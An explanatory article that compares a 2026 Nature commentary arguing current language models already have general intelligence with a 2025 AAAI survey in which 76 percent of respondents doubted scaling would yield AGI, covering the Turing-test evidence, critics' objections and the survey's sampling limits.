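# The Nature commentary's claim that AGI has arrived and the survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted current approaches

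## The commentary, the survey and how they came to be compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad cognitive ability at about the human level, covering mathematics, conversation, planning, writing and most other mental tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has built it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In February 2026 four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, in the form of the large language models that the public was using every day.

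### Language models, scaling and AGI

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, cut into small pieces that are roughly words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the piece that did come next more probable. To write, the model picks a next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with only this training continues documents well but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using examples of good answers and scores for its own attempts.

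Scaling means improving such a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters while the method stays the same. Developers like it because the returns are fairly predictable. As they add computing power, the model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, so they can estimate that gain before they spend the money. But the curve doesn't directly show how much better the next model will be at, say, running a research project or noticing its own mistakes. AAAI asked its respondents to judge whether enough scaling would eventually produce general intelligence as well as better prediction.

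AGI is the least settled of the three terms. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term was once used mainly in technical papers and that its meaning has since become looser. Some people use it for a system that matches an ordinary person across most mental tasks, others for one that learns as well as a person does, and others for one that could do most paid work. A model could meet one of these standards but not another, so two people can agree about what it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

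### The AAAI survey, March 2025

AAAI (2025) published the survey as part of a much larger report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then the society's president, picked a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, announced its release on 7 March, after Rossi had presented it at the society's annual conference. The report has 17 chapters on subjects from reasoning and robotics to geopolitics, including one on AGI. Industry researchers helped write it. The panel included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as well as academics such as Stuart Russell and Rodney Brooks, and the outside contributors to the AGI chapter were Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

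Rossi also wanted the opinion of the wider AAAI community, and 475 people answered a questionnaire on the report's topics. Each chapter summarizes the relevant answers. According to the summary in the AGI chapter, which Machine Learning Times later quoted, 76 percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in yielding AGI. The 24 panel members did not vote on this figure.

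In the summary, the panel interprets the answers as suggesting doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient for general intelligence. That goes a little further than the question did. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more good idea, which researchers could add to today's neural networks, would answer "unlikely" to the question about scaling but might still have faith in the paradigm.

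Rossi had asked for non-technical writing so that policymakers, funding agencies and the media could use the report. Barfield (2025) used it in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, a story for the news agency AFP dated 28 March, which contrasted the 76 percent with claims by the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written the month before that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. For the opposing view, Barfield cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not believe that scaling up LLMs alone would lead to human-level AI, and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who thought the companies had investments to justify.

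Barfield also reported a less cynical explanation of the split from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who said that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them. If he is right, company staff and academics would disagree even if neither group had better evidence. This is a sensible explanation of the 2025 dispute, but it does little to explain the 2026 one, in which the people announcing AGI were professors.

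Other outlets reported the question less precisely. It had asked about current AI approaches in general, which include LLMs and much else. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed it to the scaling of LLMs, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* did the same in its headline. TechSpot stayed closer to the original, with a paraphrase about adding computing power and data to current models. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* kept the wording about current approaches in its text, but its title turned "unlikely" into the much stronger "dead end". A respondent who gave scaling a one in four chance of producing AGI could reasonably have chosen "unlikely". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like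 AI* attributed the verdict to a panel of hundreds of researchers, confusing the panel of 24 with the 475 people who filled in the questionnaire.

The leading public systems that spring included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Live Science reported that recent releases seemed to be stagnating and that OpenAI's long-rumored GPT-5 had not appeared. DeepSeek had matched expensive American models at a fraction of the cost, which made the enormous spending on scale look doubtful. Russell told the outlet that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive".

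That same month, researchers at the University of California San Diego got a contrasting result when they ran a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and decide whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

### The *Nature* commentary, February 2026

By then, four other academics at the same university were debating what such results meant. In the university's account of the episode, Erika Johnson describes about a year of discussion among Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks, whose work spans data science, philosophy and policy. Members of the AAAI panel were also still discussing AGI, which was the topic of AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential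 panel on the future of AI research* (2025), posted on 12 December as the first in a series of video discussions of chapters from the panel's report.

*Nature* had invited the four to write a Comment, an opinion piece. It appeared online in early February 2026 and ran to five pages in the 5 February issue. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". The commentary is behind a paywall, so this account relies on the university's article, the passages that philosophers quoted and discussed online, and the published replies.

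They state their thesis with little hedging. In a passage that appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they write that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* (Duignan, 2026) quotes a blunter phrase, that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved". Chen gave Johnson a conditional version: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The argument, which depends largely on that condition, is that people credit one another with general intelligence based on what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.

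OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. When the commentary appeared at the start of February 2026, the leading public systems were its successor GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. None of these three was available to the people who answered the AAAI questionnaire.

Daily Nous posted about the commentary on the day it was published. Most of the philosophers who commented there were unconvinced, some of them sharply, although Martin Peterson found the piece "pretty good and convincing". Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine*, dated 5 February 2026, judged the conclusion plausible. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus expanded a short reply they had published in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking ever better statistical approximation for intelligence, and of changing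 what AGI had historically meant.

Johnson, Daily Nous and Mindplex all covered the commentary without mentioning the AAAI survey. The two are compared here because both concern progress toward AGI. Anyone who had read in the spring of 2025 that three quarters of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI, and who then read in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, would want to know which to believe.

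### The two claims

Most of the survey's respondents thought that scaling up the AI approaches of early 2025 was unlikely to produce AGI. In giving that answer, they did not rule out AGI by another route or commit to a date for it.

Chen and three colleagues claim that current LLMs, meaning those of early 2026, have general intelligence by the standards that people reasonably apply to each other. The claim classifies existing systems, so its truth does not depend on how developers built them. Johnson reports that the four do not require the models to be perfect or to surpass humanity as a whole, since no individual person meets either requirement.

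So the claims do not logically contradict each other. Both could be true if something besides scaling produced the models of 2026. Developers had by then worked extensively on reasoning models, which Live Science described as using more time and computing power on each query, and it is debatable whether that is scaling or a new method. Both could also be true if the respondents and the four academics meant different things by AGI. And a forecast that something is unlikely can be reasonable even if the thing happens, although a majority this large would need to explain its forecast if it happened within a year.

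The commentary and the survey seriously conflict on the most natural reading, in which AGI means roughly the same thing in both and the LLMs of 2026 were developed from those of 2025 mainly by scaling. On that reading, most respondents doubted that scaling would produce what Chen and colleagues say it has produced.

The commentary appeared eleven months after the survey report, and longer still after the respondents gave their answers. Some of the evidence Chen and colleagues rely on did not exist when AAAI ran its survey. For example, AI systems first reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. Some of the 475 respondents may well have changed their minds since the survey.

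But the delay cannot fully explain why informed people reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of system. The Turing test result dates from the same month as the AAAI report, and GPT-4.5 was a product of the kind of scaling that the respondents doubted. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote after the commentary and knew about the newer models and the mathematical results, but still concluded that nobody had built AGI.

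## The commentary's case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can do. They think this definition has a problem, which Duraisamy (2026) sums up as "which human?" in the sympathetic blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. A tax lawyer, for example, usually can't prove theorems in number theory. If the human in the definition is a composite of the world's best experts, then no actual person is generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a standard that ordinary people meet, and ask whether current models meet it too.

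### What general intelligence requires

The commentary's first premise is that humans have general intelligence. Some people doubt that general intelligence exists. The authors call this view coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse" in a passage quoted on Daily Nous. That is reasonable in a five-page article, but it leaves them with little to offer anyone who rejects the premise. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply by a philosopher, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

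According to a passage that a commenter quotes under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the authors work out the concept of general intelligence from actual and hypothetical cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", rather than stipulating a definition. People clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, although it beats everyone at arithmetic. The authors accept that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

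They draw a two-part standard from the cases, by which general intelligence means having "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this standard in order to criticize it in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth is ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. A chess program doesn't qualify because it lacks breadth. Depth is strong performance within those domains. The clear cases determine how much is sufficient, so a machine needs about as much of each as people have.

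Johnson lists four things that the authors say general intelligence does not require. One is perfection, because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty. Duraisamy quotes the authors as writing, "We don't expect a physicist to match Einstein's insights". Another is mastery of every task. No person has that, and other species can do things that people can't. An octopus, for example, controls eight arms independently. General intelligence also doesn't have to work the way the human brain does, since the brain is only one possible design. And it doesn't have to exceed human ability. Chen told Johnson that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, which is well beyond the human level.

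Most critics would grant that AGI needn't be perfect or superhuman. The claim that it needn't work the way humans do is much more contentious, and the argument depends on it. If that claim is right, nobody can disqualify an LLM just because it produces text by predicting the next piece. Salvaggio traces this part of the case to functionalism, a theory of mind that, as he describes it, counts a machine as intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

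### From behavior to intelligence

People can't look inside one another's heads to check for understanding. The commentary argues that people "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" and should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who rejects the commentary's conclusion, identified this argument on Daily Nous as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence.

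Suppose a new colleague explains a difficult contract, finds an error in the budget and then persuades a furious customer to stay. Each success might have another explanation; perhaps she had seen the contract before, or somebody had told her about the error. But as she succeeds in more unrelated areas, these explanations become less plausible, and it becomes easier to believe that she is intelligent. "No single test is definitive", the authors write, "but evidence accumulates." They think the evidence about LLMs has accumulated in the same way.

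The inference from behavior to intelligence is weaker when another explanation fits the behavior well, and critics have one for LLMs that nobody would propose for a human colleague. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which the models generate text already explains their behavior without adding intelligence.

As Johnson describes it, the authors sort their evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The authors say the leading LLMs already meet the first two levels. They don't claim that LLMs meet the third, which few humans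 reach, but the commentary was published before AI systems solved open mathematical problems later in 2026.

Chen lists the evidence briefly in the abstract for *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, an Osher Lifelong Learning Institute public talk. According to the abstract, LLMs pass the Turing test, perform at gold-medal level in international mathematics competitions, solve PhD-level problems in multiple fields and help with frontier scientific research.

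The authors think this is more than enough, because people credit one another with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". Few people have an olympiad medal, and nobody requires one before deciding that someone can think. On their view, a person qualifies by reaching the first tier, so LLMs, which reach the second, qualify comfortably.

But the margin is comfortable only if performance on one task is as good a sign of wider ability in a machine as in a person. Someone who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly follow a recipe and notice when a friend is upset. With an LLM, each of these abilities needs separate checking. Duraisamy, who found the commentary excellent, calls the models "jagged" because they perform like experts on some cognitive tasks and fail at others. He concludes that a jagged form of AGI is here and that AGI without that qualification isn't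 far away, which is a slightly weaker claim than the commentary's. Marcus and his co-authors go further and deny that success on benchmarks (standardized tests) entails general intelligence.

### The Turing test in San Diego

Strong evidence for the first tier came from the authors' own university. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report the experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. (Benjamin Bergen, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the commentary.)

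In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen. One witness was a person and the other an AI system, and both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which one was. This three-party format is probably harder for a machine than the simpler two-party version, in which a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human, because the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person. In an earlier two-party study by the same researchers, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time.

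Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

They were mainly interested in GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For comparison they added GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a period and mostly answers in fewer than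 five words. They delayed every AI system's messages briefly, depending on length, because an instant reply would have revealed that it came from a machine.

This table shows how often interrogators picked each AI system as the human:

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
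| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time, so a system passes if its rate isn't significantly below 50 percent. Careless interrogators would pass any system by this standard. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out, and interrogators in both groups identified the human well above chance when ELIZA was the alternative. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human significantly more than 50 percent of the time in both groups.

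Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama reliably passed. Jones and Bergen don't think this matters much. They argue that developers could train a model to adopt the persona by default, and that models are flexible partly because a prompt can change their behavior so easily. They also point out that slang and missing periods can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual human in the same game.

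The result is weaker evidence about intelligence, though. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons for judging it human, and the persona prompt instructed the models not to show much knowledge of the world. GPT-4o, which can write working programs, scored about the same as ELIZA, which can only rearrange what the user types. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures "humanlikeness", and that any evidence it gives about intelligence should be considered alongside other evidence.

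The experiment supports the commentary's claim about adequate conversation, but little beyond that. The case for AGI depends mostly on the expert tier, which supports it only if the models' success at hard problems reflects general ability.

### Answers to the objections

Much of the commentary answers arguments that LLMs aren't intelligent. The best known is that they are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. As Johnson reports it, this objection implies that LLMs must fail on truly new problems, so it can be tested. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a blog post by a reader who came to the commentary as a skeptic, says the parrot explanation starts to fail when models write working code for new problems and apply knowledge in unfamiliar contexts. A defender can always reply that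 the problem wasn't new enough, which is often hard to check because the training data is so large. Leon Bergen concedes that the builders of these systems don't know why they succeeded, which is compatible with the systems having understanding but isn't evidence that they do.

Critics also say that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they behave. The authors answer that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this definition, an LLM has a model of bookshelves if it can correctly say what will happen to one when someone removes a bracket. Critics who care about the internal representation itself will not accept correct answers as sufficient.

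A related complaint is that LLMs know only words. In a sentence Salvaggio quotes, the authors call language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". On this view, a model trained on enough language has learned about the world, even if secondhand. Salvaggio thinks the knowledge appears only when a human reader interprets the text.

The authors reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was not thought less intelligent as a result. They conclude that general intelligence does not require the ability to move, and that critics demand a body only of AI.

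This counters the view that a thinker must be able to move. But the case for bodies in the AAAI panel report, in a chapter Alan Mackworth chaired, is mostly about learning. According to the chapter, text leaves out the common sense that everyone takes for granted, and a system that only watches the world can't learn how to act in it. Hawking's example doesn't answer that argument, because he spent his childhood learning through an able body. The alien example might not either, depending on how the alien grew up. The chapter acknowledges that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, so the dispute is partly about what LLMs can learn by other means.

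The commentary concedes that LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted. Even coding agents, which can draft features and fix bugs on their own, typically wait for a user to give them a task. But the commentary argues that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and compares LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. In the commentary's view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility. The blogger who began as a skeptic hesitates most over this argument, because forming goals and acting on them seem to the blogger to be a core part of intelligence. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, was unconvinced for a similar reason.

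Most users have seen a model hallucinate, which means confidently stating something false. The authors say that this is becoming less common, and that people are still considered intelligent even though they have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them with confidence. The comparison shows that an intelligent being can make errors, but it is less clear whether the two kinds of error are alike. One commenter on Daily Nous thought that a human expert would be much better at stating the limits of their own knowledge.

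Finally, children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of data. The commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of chess skill, but the comparison assumes that intelligence is more like being good at chess than like learning it quickly. Many people would say that the player who needed one year was more intelligent.

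Several times, a critic names something that LLMs lack, and the authors reply by describing someone who lacks it and is intelligent anyway. One such example is enough to show that a trait isn't strictly necessary, but each person described lacks only one or two of the traits. Hawking had goals and a childhood, and people with false memories learned to talk from a tiny fraction of an LLM's training data. An LLM lacks several of these things at once, and the commentary's only example like that is an idealized oracle. Someone could accept each reply and still think that general intelligence requires most of the items on the list.

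### Why people resist the conclusion

If the evidence is as clear as the commentary's subtitle claims, its authors need to explain why so many informed people disagree. In an abstract for the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute, Chen calls the denial "part conceptual, part emotional, and part commercial".

The conceptual part is that the definition is ambiguous. People who hear "AGI" may think of a system that never makes mistakes or does everything better than everyone, and they can see that nobody has built one. This explanation has some merit, although *Turing cycles* argues that the commentary's authors are partly responsible because they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind the androids of science fiction.

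The commercial part concerns who sets the standards. Johnson reports the authors' view that industry leaders often judge AI by profitability, and therefore ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries. A company deciding whether to replace its accounts department has good reason to insist on reliability. But the authors argue that such demands concern a product's value, and that an intelligent system can be slow, expensive and unprofitable, just as an intelligent person can. Commercial motives can also encourage claims about AGI, since a company looking for investors may gain from announcing that it is close.

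The emotional part is unease about human uniqueness. Belkin told Johnson that the subject "challenges human exceptionalism". He compared the arrival of AGI to Copernicus moving humanity from the center of the universe and Darwin ending its privileged place in nature. In 1950 Turing described a "heads in the sand" response, in which people deny that machines can think because they dread the consequences. The authors recommend responding to such feelings with compassionate curiosity.

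Some opponents may well be uneasy in this way, but unease is a poor explanation of the AAAI survey. The great majority of respondents gave AI as one of their main fields of study, and people who chose to work on machine intelligence are unlikely to be frightened of the idea. Even if opponents have a motive for denying that AGI has arrived, that isn't evidence that it has, so this part of the commentary can't make up for any gap in the rest.

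### The same claim in 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who has worked at Google and Stanford, made a similar claim before the commentary. In their 2023 *Noema* essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that the most important parts of AGI had already arrived with ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but users could program it for any kind of calculation, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. People now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and the two writers expected the 2023 models to be seen in the same way eventually.

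They found five kinds of generality in those models. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, and perform many different tasks, from translation to customer service. They could handle images, and in some cases sound and video, as well as text. They worked in dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions for tasks they hadn't been trained on, which is known as in-context learning. In the essay's example, a user defines "equiantonyms" in the prompt as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, then asks for examples. The essay presents this ability as the most important of the five because it extends what a model can do from the tasks in its training data to anything a user can describe.

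In the essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish two kinds of criticism that the later debate often conflates. An empirical critic says that a method won't work, and must concede if a system built that way passes a well-designed test. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also be built a certain way to count as AGI, whatever tests it passes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism and say that critics should improve any test that isn't good enough. The commentary similarly denies that intelligence has to work as it does in humans.

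The two pieces also explain the resistance in similar ways. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute it to skepticism about metrics, commitment to rival theories of AI, belief in human exceptionalism, and worry about the economic consequences. They consider the skepticism about metrics healthy, because a person who passes a law exam can usually do a lot of other legal work, whereas developers may have tuned a model narrowly to the exam's types of question. Although the models of 2023 could pass the exams, they did not consider those models qualified to be lawyers or doctors. The same caution applies to the commentary's expert tier.

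The commentary claims more than the essay does. The essay acknowledges that the models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and it scores general intelligence on many dimensions instead of treating it as a yes-or-no matter. Its argument rests mostly on the breadth of what the models could do. The commentary also claims depth, up to the level of human experts, which would have been much harder to defend in 2023. However, one reader of the commentary, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, commented at Leiter Reports that LLMs had already had human-level intelligence for more than two years.

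By the essay's standard, AGI already existed when AAAI sent out its questionnaire, and scaling had contributed a good deal to it. Most respondents evidently used a more demanding standard, or didn't think the models met even this one. Yet Norvig, who had already claimed in print that AGI existed, was also one of the outside contributors to the panel report's AGI chapter, which reports the researchers' doubts.

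## What the 76 percent figure measures

The 76 percent figure comes from one sentence on page 66 of the panel report, in the summary of answers about AGI. Journalists have mostly treated it as the opinion of AI researchers in general. Whether that is justified depends largely on who answered the survey, and AAAI published only some information about them.

### Who answered

Rossi describes the 475 respondents in her introduction to the panel report. About 20 percent (roughly 95 people) were students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67 percent, and 19 percent (roughly 90 people) worked mainly in corporate research. North America accounted for 53 percent of respondents, Asia for 20 percent and Europe for 19 percent. The figures don't show how many of the corporate researchers had worked on large language models, so readers can't tell from them whether the people who build these systems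 shared the doubt.

AAAI's office staff prepared and delivered the questionnaire. Rossi's introduction doesn't state how many people were invited or how, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. The 475 people who answered are probably a fair guide to the rest if 1,000 received the questionnaire, since that would be nearly half, but if 20,000 received it, only about one in forty answered, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject or annoyed by it.

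The AAAI community may also differ from the rest of the field. Among the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work on explicit facts and rules instead of learned numerical weights. Anyone who believes this will almost certainly doubt that scaling up today's neural networks is enough. In the written comments on AI agents, several people complained that LLMs were overemphasized and wondered whether they were just a current trend. These respondents may be right, but a survey of people who train language models for a living could easily have produced a different result.

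### The question and its retellings

The summary on page 66 doesn't define AGI, set a deadline or list the approaches that count as current. Some respondents may have thought only of bigger LLMs, while others may have included the reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek had recently released. Someone who thought only of bigger LLMs could expect AGI to come from reasoning models and still answer "unlikely".

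The summary also combines "unlikely" with "very unlikely", which hides how strong the doubt was. The share of people who doubt something can be much higher than the probability they give to its failure. For example, if everyone in the 76 percent gave scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI and everyone else gave it 70 percent, the average would be 32 percent. A government told that existing methods had a one in three chance of producing human-level AI would probably start planning for it.

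Like Live Science and The Decoder, RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* replaced "current AI approaches" with language models. This is a minor mistake, because LLMs are among the current approaches, and a person who thinks that scaling up all of them is unlikely to work should think the same about LLMs alone. The Decoder made a worse mistake by leaving the word "scaling" out of its headline about skepticism that language models would achieve AGI. That wording also covers LLMs with new components or training methods, which the question about scaling did not. This matters when comparing the survey with the *Nature* commentary, because Chen and colleagues make a claim about LLMs regardless of how developers improved them.

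Other versions changed the description of the respondents. Inside Telecom's *We're Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say* attributed the warnings to "leading researchers", which fits the 24 panel members but not the survey respondents, one-fifth of whom were students. TechSpot called all 475 respondents AI researchers, as Smith had in announcing the report. This is defensible, since doctoral students do research and the vast majority of respondents listed AI as a primary field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes the 475 as members of AAAI, which Rossi doesn't state in the introduction.

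The figure has also been reported as current opinion long after the survey. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) said that 76 percent of researchers "consider" scaling unlikely to achieve AGI. The article dates the survey to March 2025, but the present tense suggests that opinion hasn't changed in the 19 months since. Voss also connects the researchers' answer to diminishing returns in hardware efficiency and training data, whereas the summary gives no reasons for it.

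### How many people the figure represents

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, 36 percent chose the gap between perception and reality in AI, and 31 percent chose embodied AI, which concerns robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The summary of the AGI answers doesn't give the share who chose AGI, so we can't calculate how many people doubted scaling by taking 76 percent of all 475 respondents.

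The size of the group is easier to estimate for two other topics, because the panel report gives their results to two decimal places. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 58.75, 49.38 and 71.88 percent match 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160. In the chapter on AI agents, 29.34 and 68.86 percent match 49 and 115 people out of 167. So about a third of the respondents probably answered the questions on each of these topics. AGI may have attracted more people because it is controversial, or fewer because many researchers dislike the term.

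This table shows what the 76 percent would mean if AGI had attracted as many respondents as each of the other topics:

| Topic used for comparison | People answering | 76 percent of them | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 261 | 198 | ±5 points |
| Perception and reality | 171 | 130 | ±6 points |
| AI agents | 167 | 127 | ±6 points |
| Ethics and safety | 160 | 122 | ±7 points |
| Embodied AI | 147 | 112 | ±7 points |

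The sampling margin is the 95 percent margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / *n*), where *n* is the number of respondents. If AAAI had picked *n* people at random from a large community, the survey result would fall within this distance of the community's true share about 19 times in 20. With 147 respondents, the range is 69 to 83 percent. Even for the smallest group in the table, it is very unlikely that chance alone produced the majority.

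But AAAI didn't pick respondents at random. People chose whether to take the survey and then whether to answer the AGI question, and the margin-of-error formula doesn't account for either choice. This self-selection makes the true uncertainty larger than 5 to 7 points, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the published figures.

The answers on embodied AI show how letting respondents choose their topics can bias the results. Of the people who chose that topic, 74 percent said it was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75 percent agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. People who work on robots are likely to think embodiment is important. The chapter warns readers to keep this bias in mind.

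Other chapters are less careful. The reasoning chapter says "the AAAI community appears to strongly agree" that reasoning is important, although only the 55 percent who chose the topic answered questions about it. The factuality chapter opens by saying that most scientists are pessimistic about AI's problems with factual accuracy and trustworthiness being solved soon. In the survey, around 60 percent of those who answered disagreed that either problem would be solved soon.

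The AGI answers could be biased in either direction. Enthusiasts might have chosen the topic because they work on it, in which case more than 76 percent of the wider community doubted current approaches. Critics might have chosen it because they were tired of hearing that AGI was imminent.

If the AAAI community were evenly divided, skeptics would need to have been about 3.2 times as likely as everyone else to answer the question to produce a 76 percent result, because 76 divided by 24 is about 3.2. If 60 percent of the community were skeptical, the ratio would be about 2.1. A ratio of two is plausible for a voluntary survey on a subject that annoys people. A ratio above three is harder to believe, but it can't be ruled out because the response rate is unknown. The survey is fairly good evidence that most of the AAAI community doubted scaling, but weak evidence that the share was 76 percent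 instead of, say, 65.

### The other answers on AGI

AAAI also asked what researchers and governments should do about AGI. Seventy-seven percent of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. Eighty-two percent wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private organizations developed it.

These answers are about values, so they add little to the forecast about scaling. Someone who expects AGI next year and someone who thinks it is a fantasy could both prefer to work on safe and useful systems. People can also have firm opinions about who should own AGI even if they never expect to see it. Judging by the 77 percent figure, most of these respondents probably weren't treating AGI as the main purpose of their field, which may help explain why so few defended the fastest proposed route to it.

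### Older surveys with larger samples

In its 2023 survey of 2,778 people, the research group AI Impacts had already asked respondents only some of the questions without letting them choose which. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that software assigned most questions at random to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. The group answering each question was therefore smaller than the full sample but differed from it almost entirely by chance.

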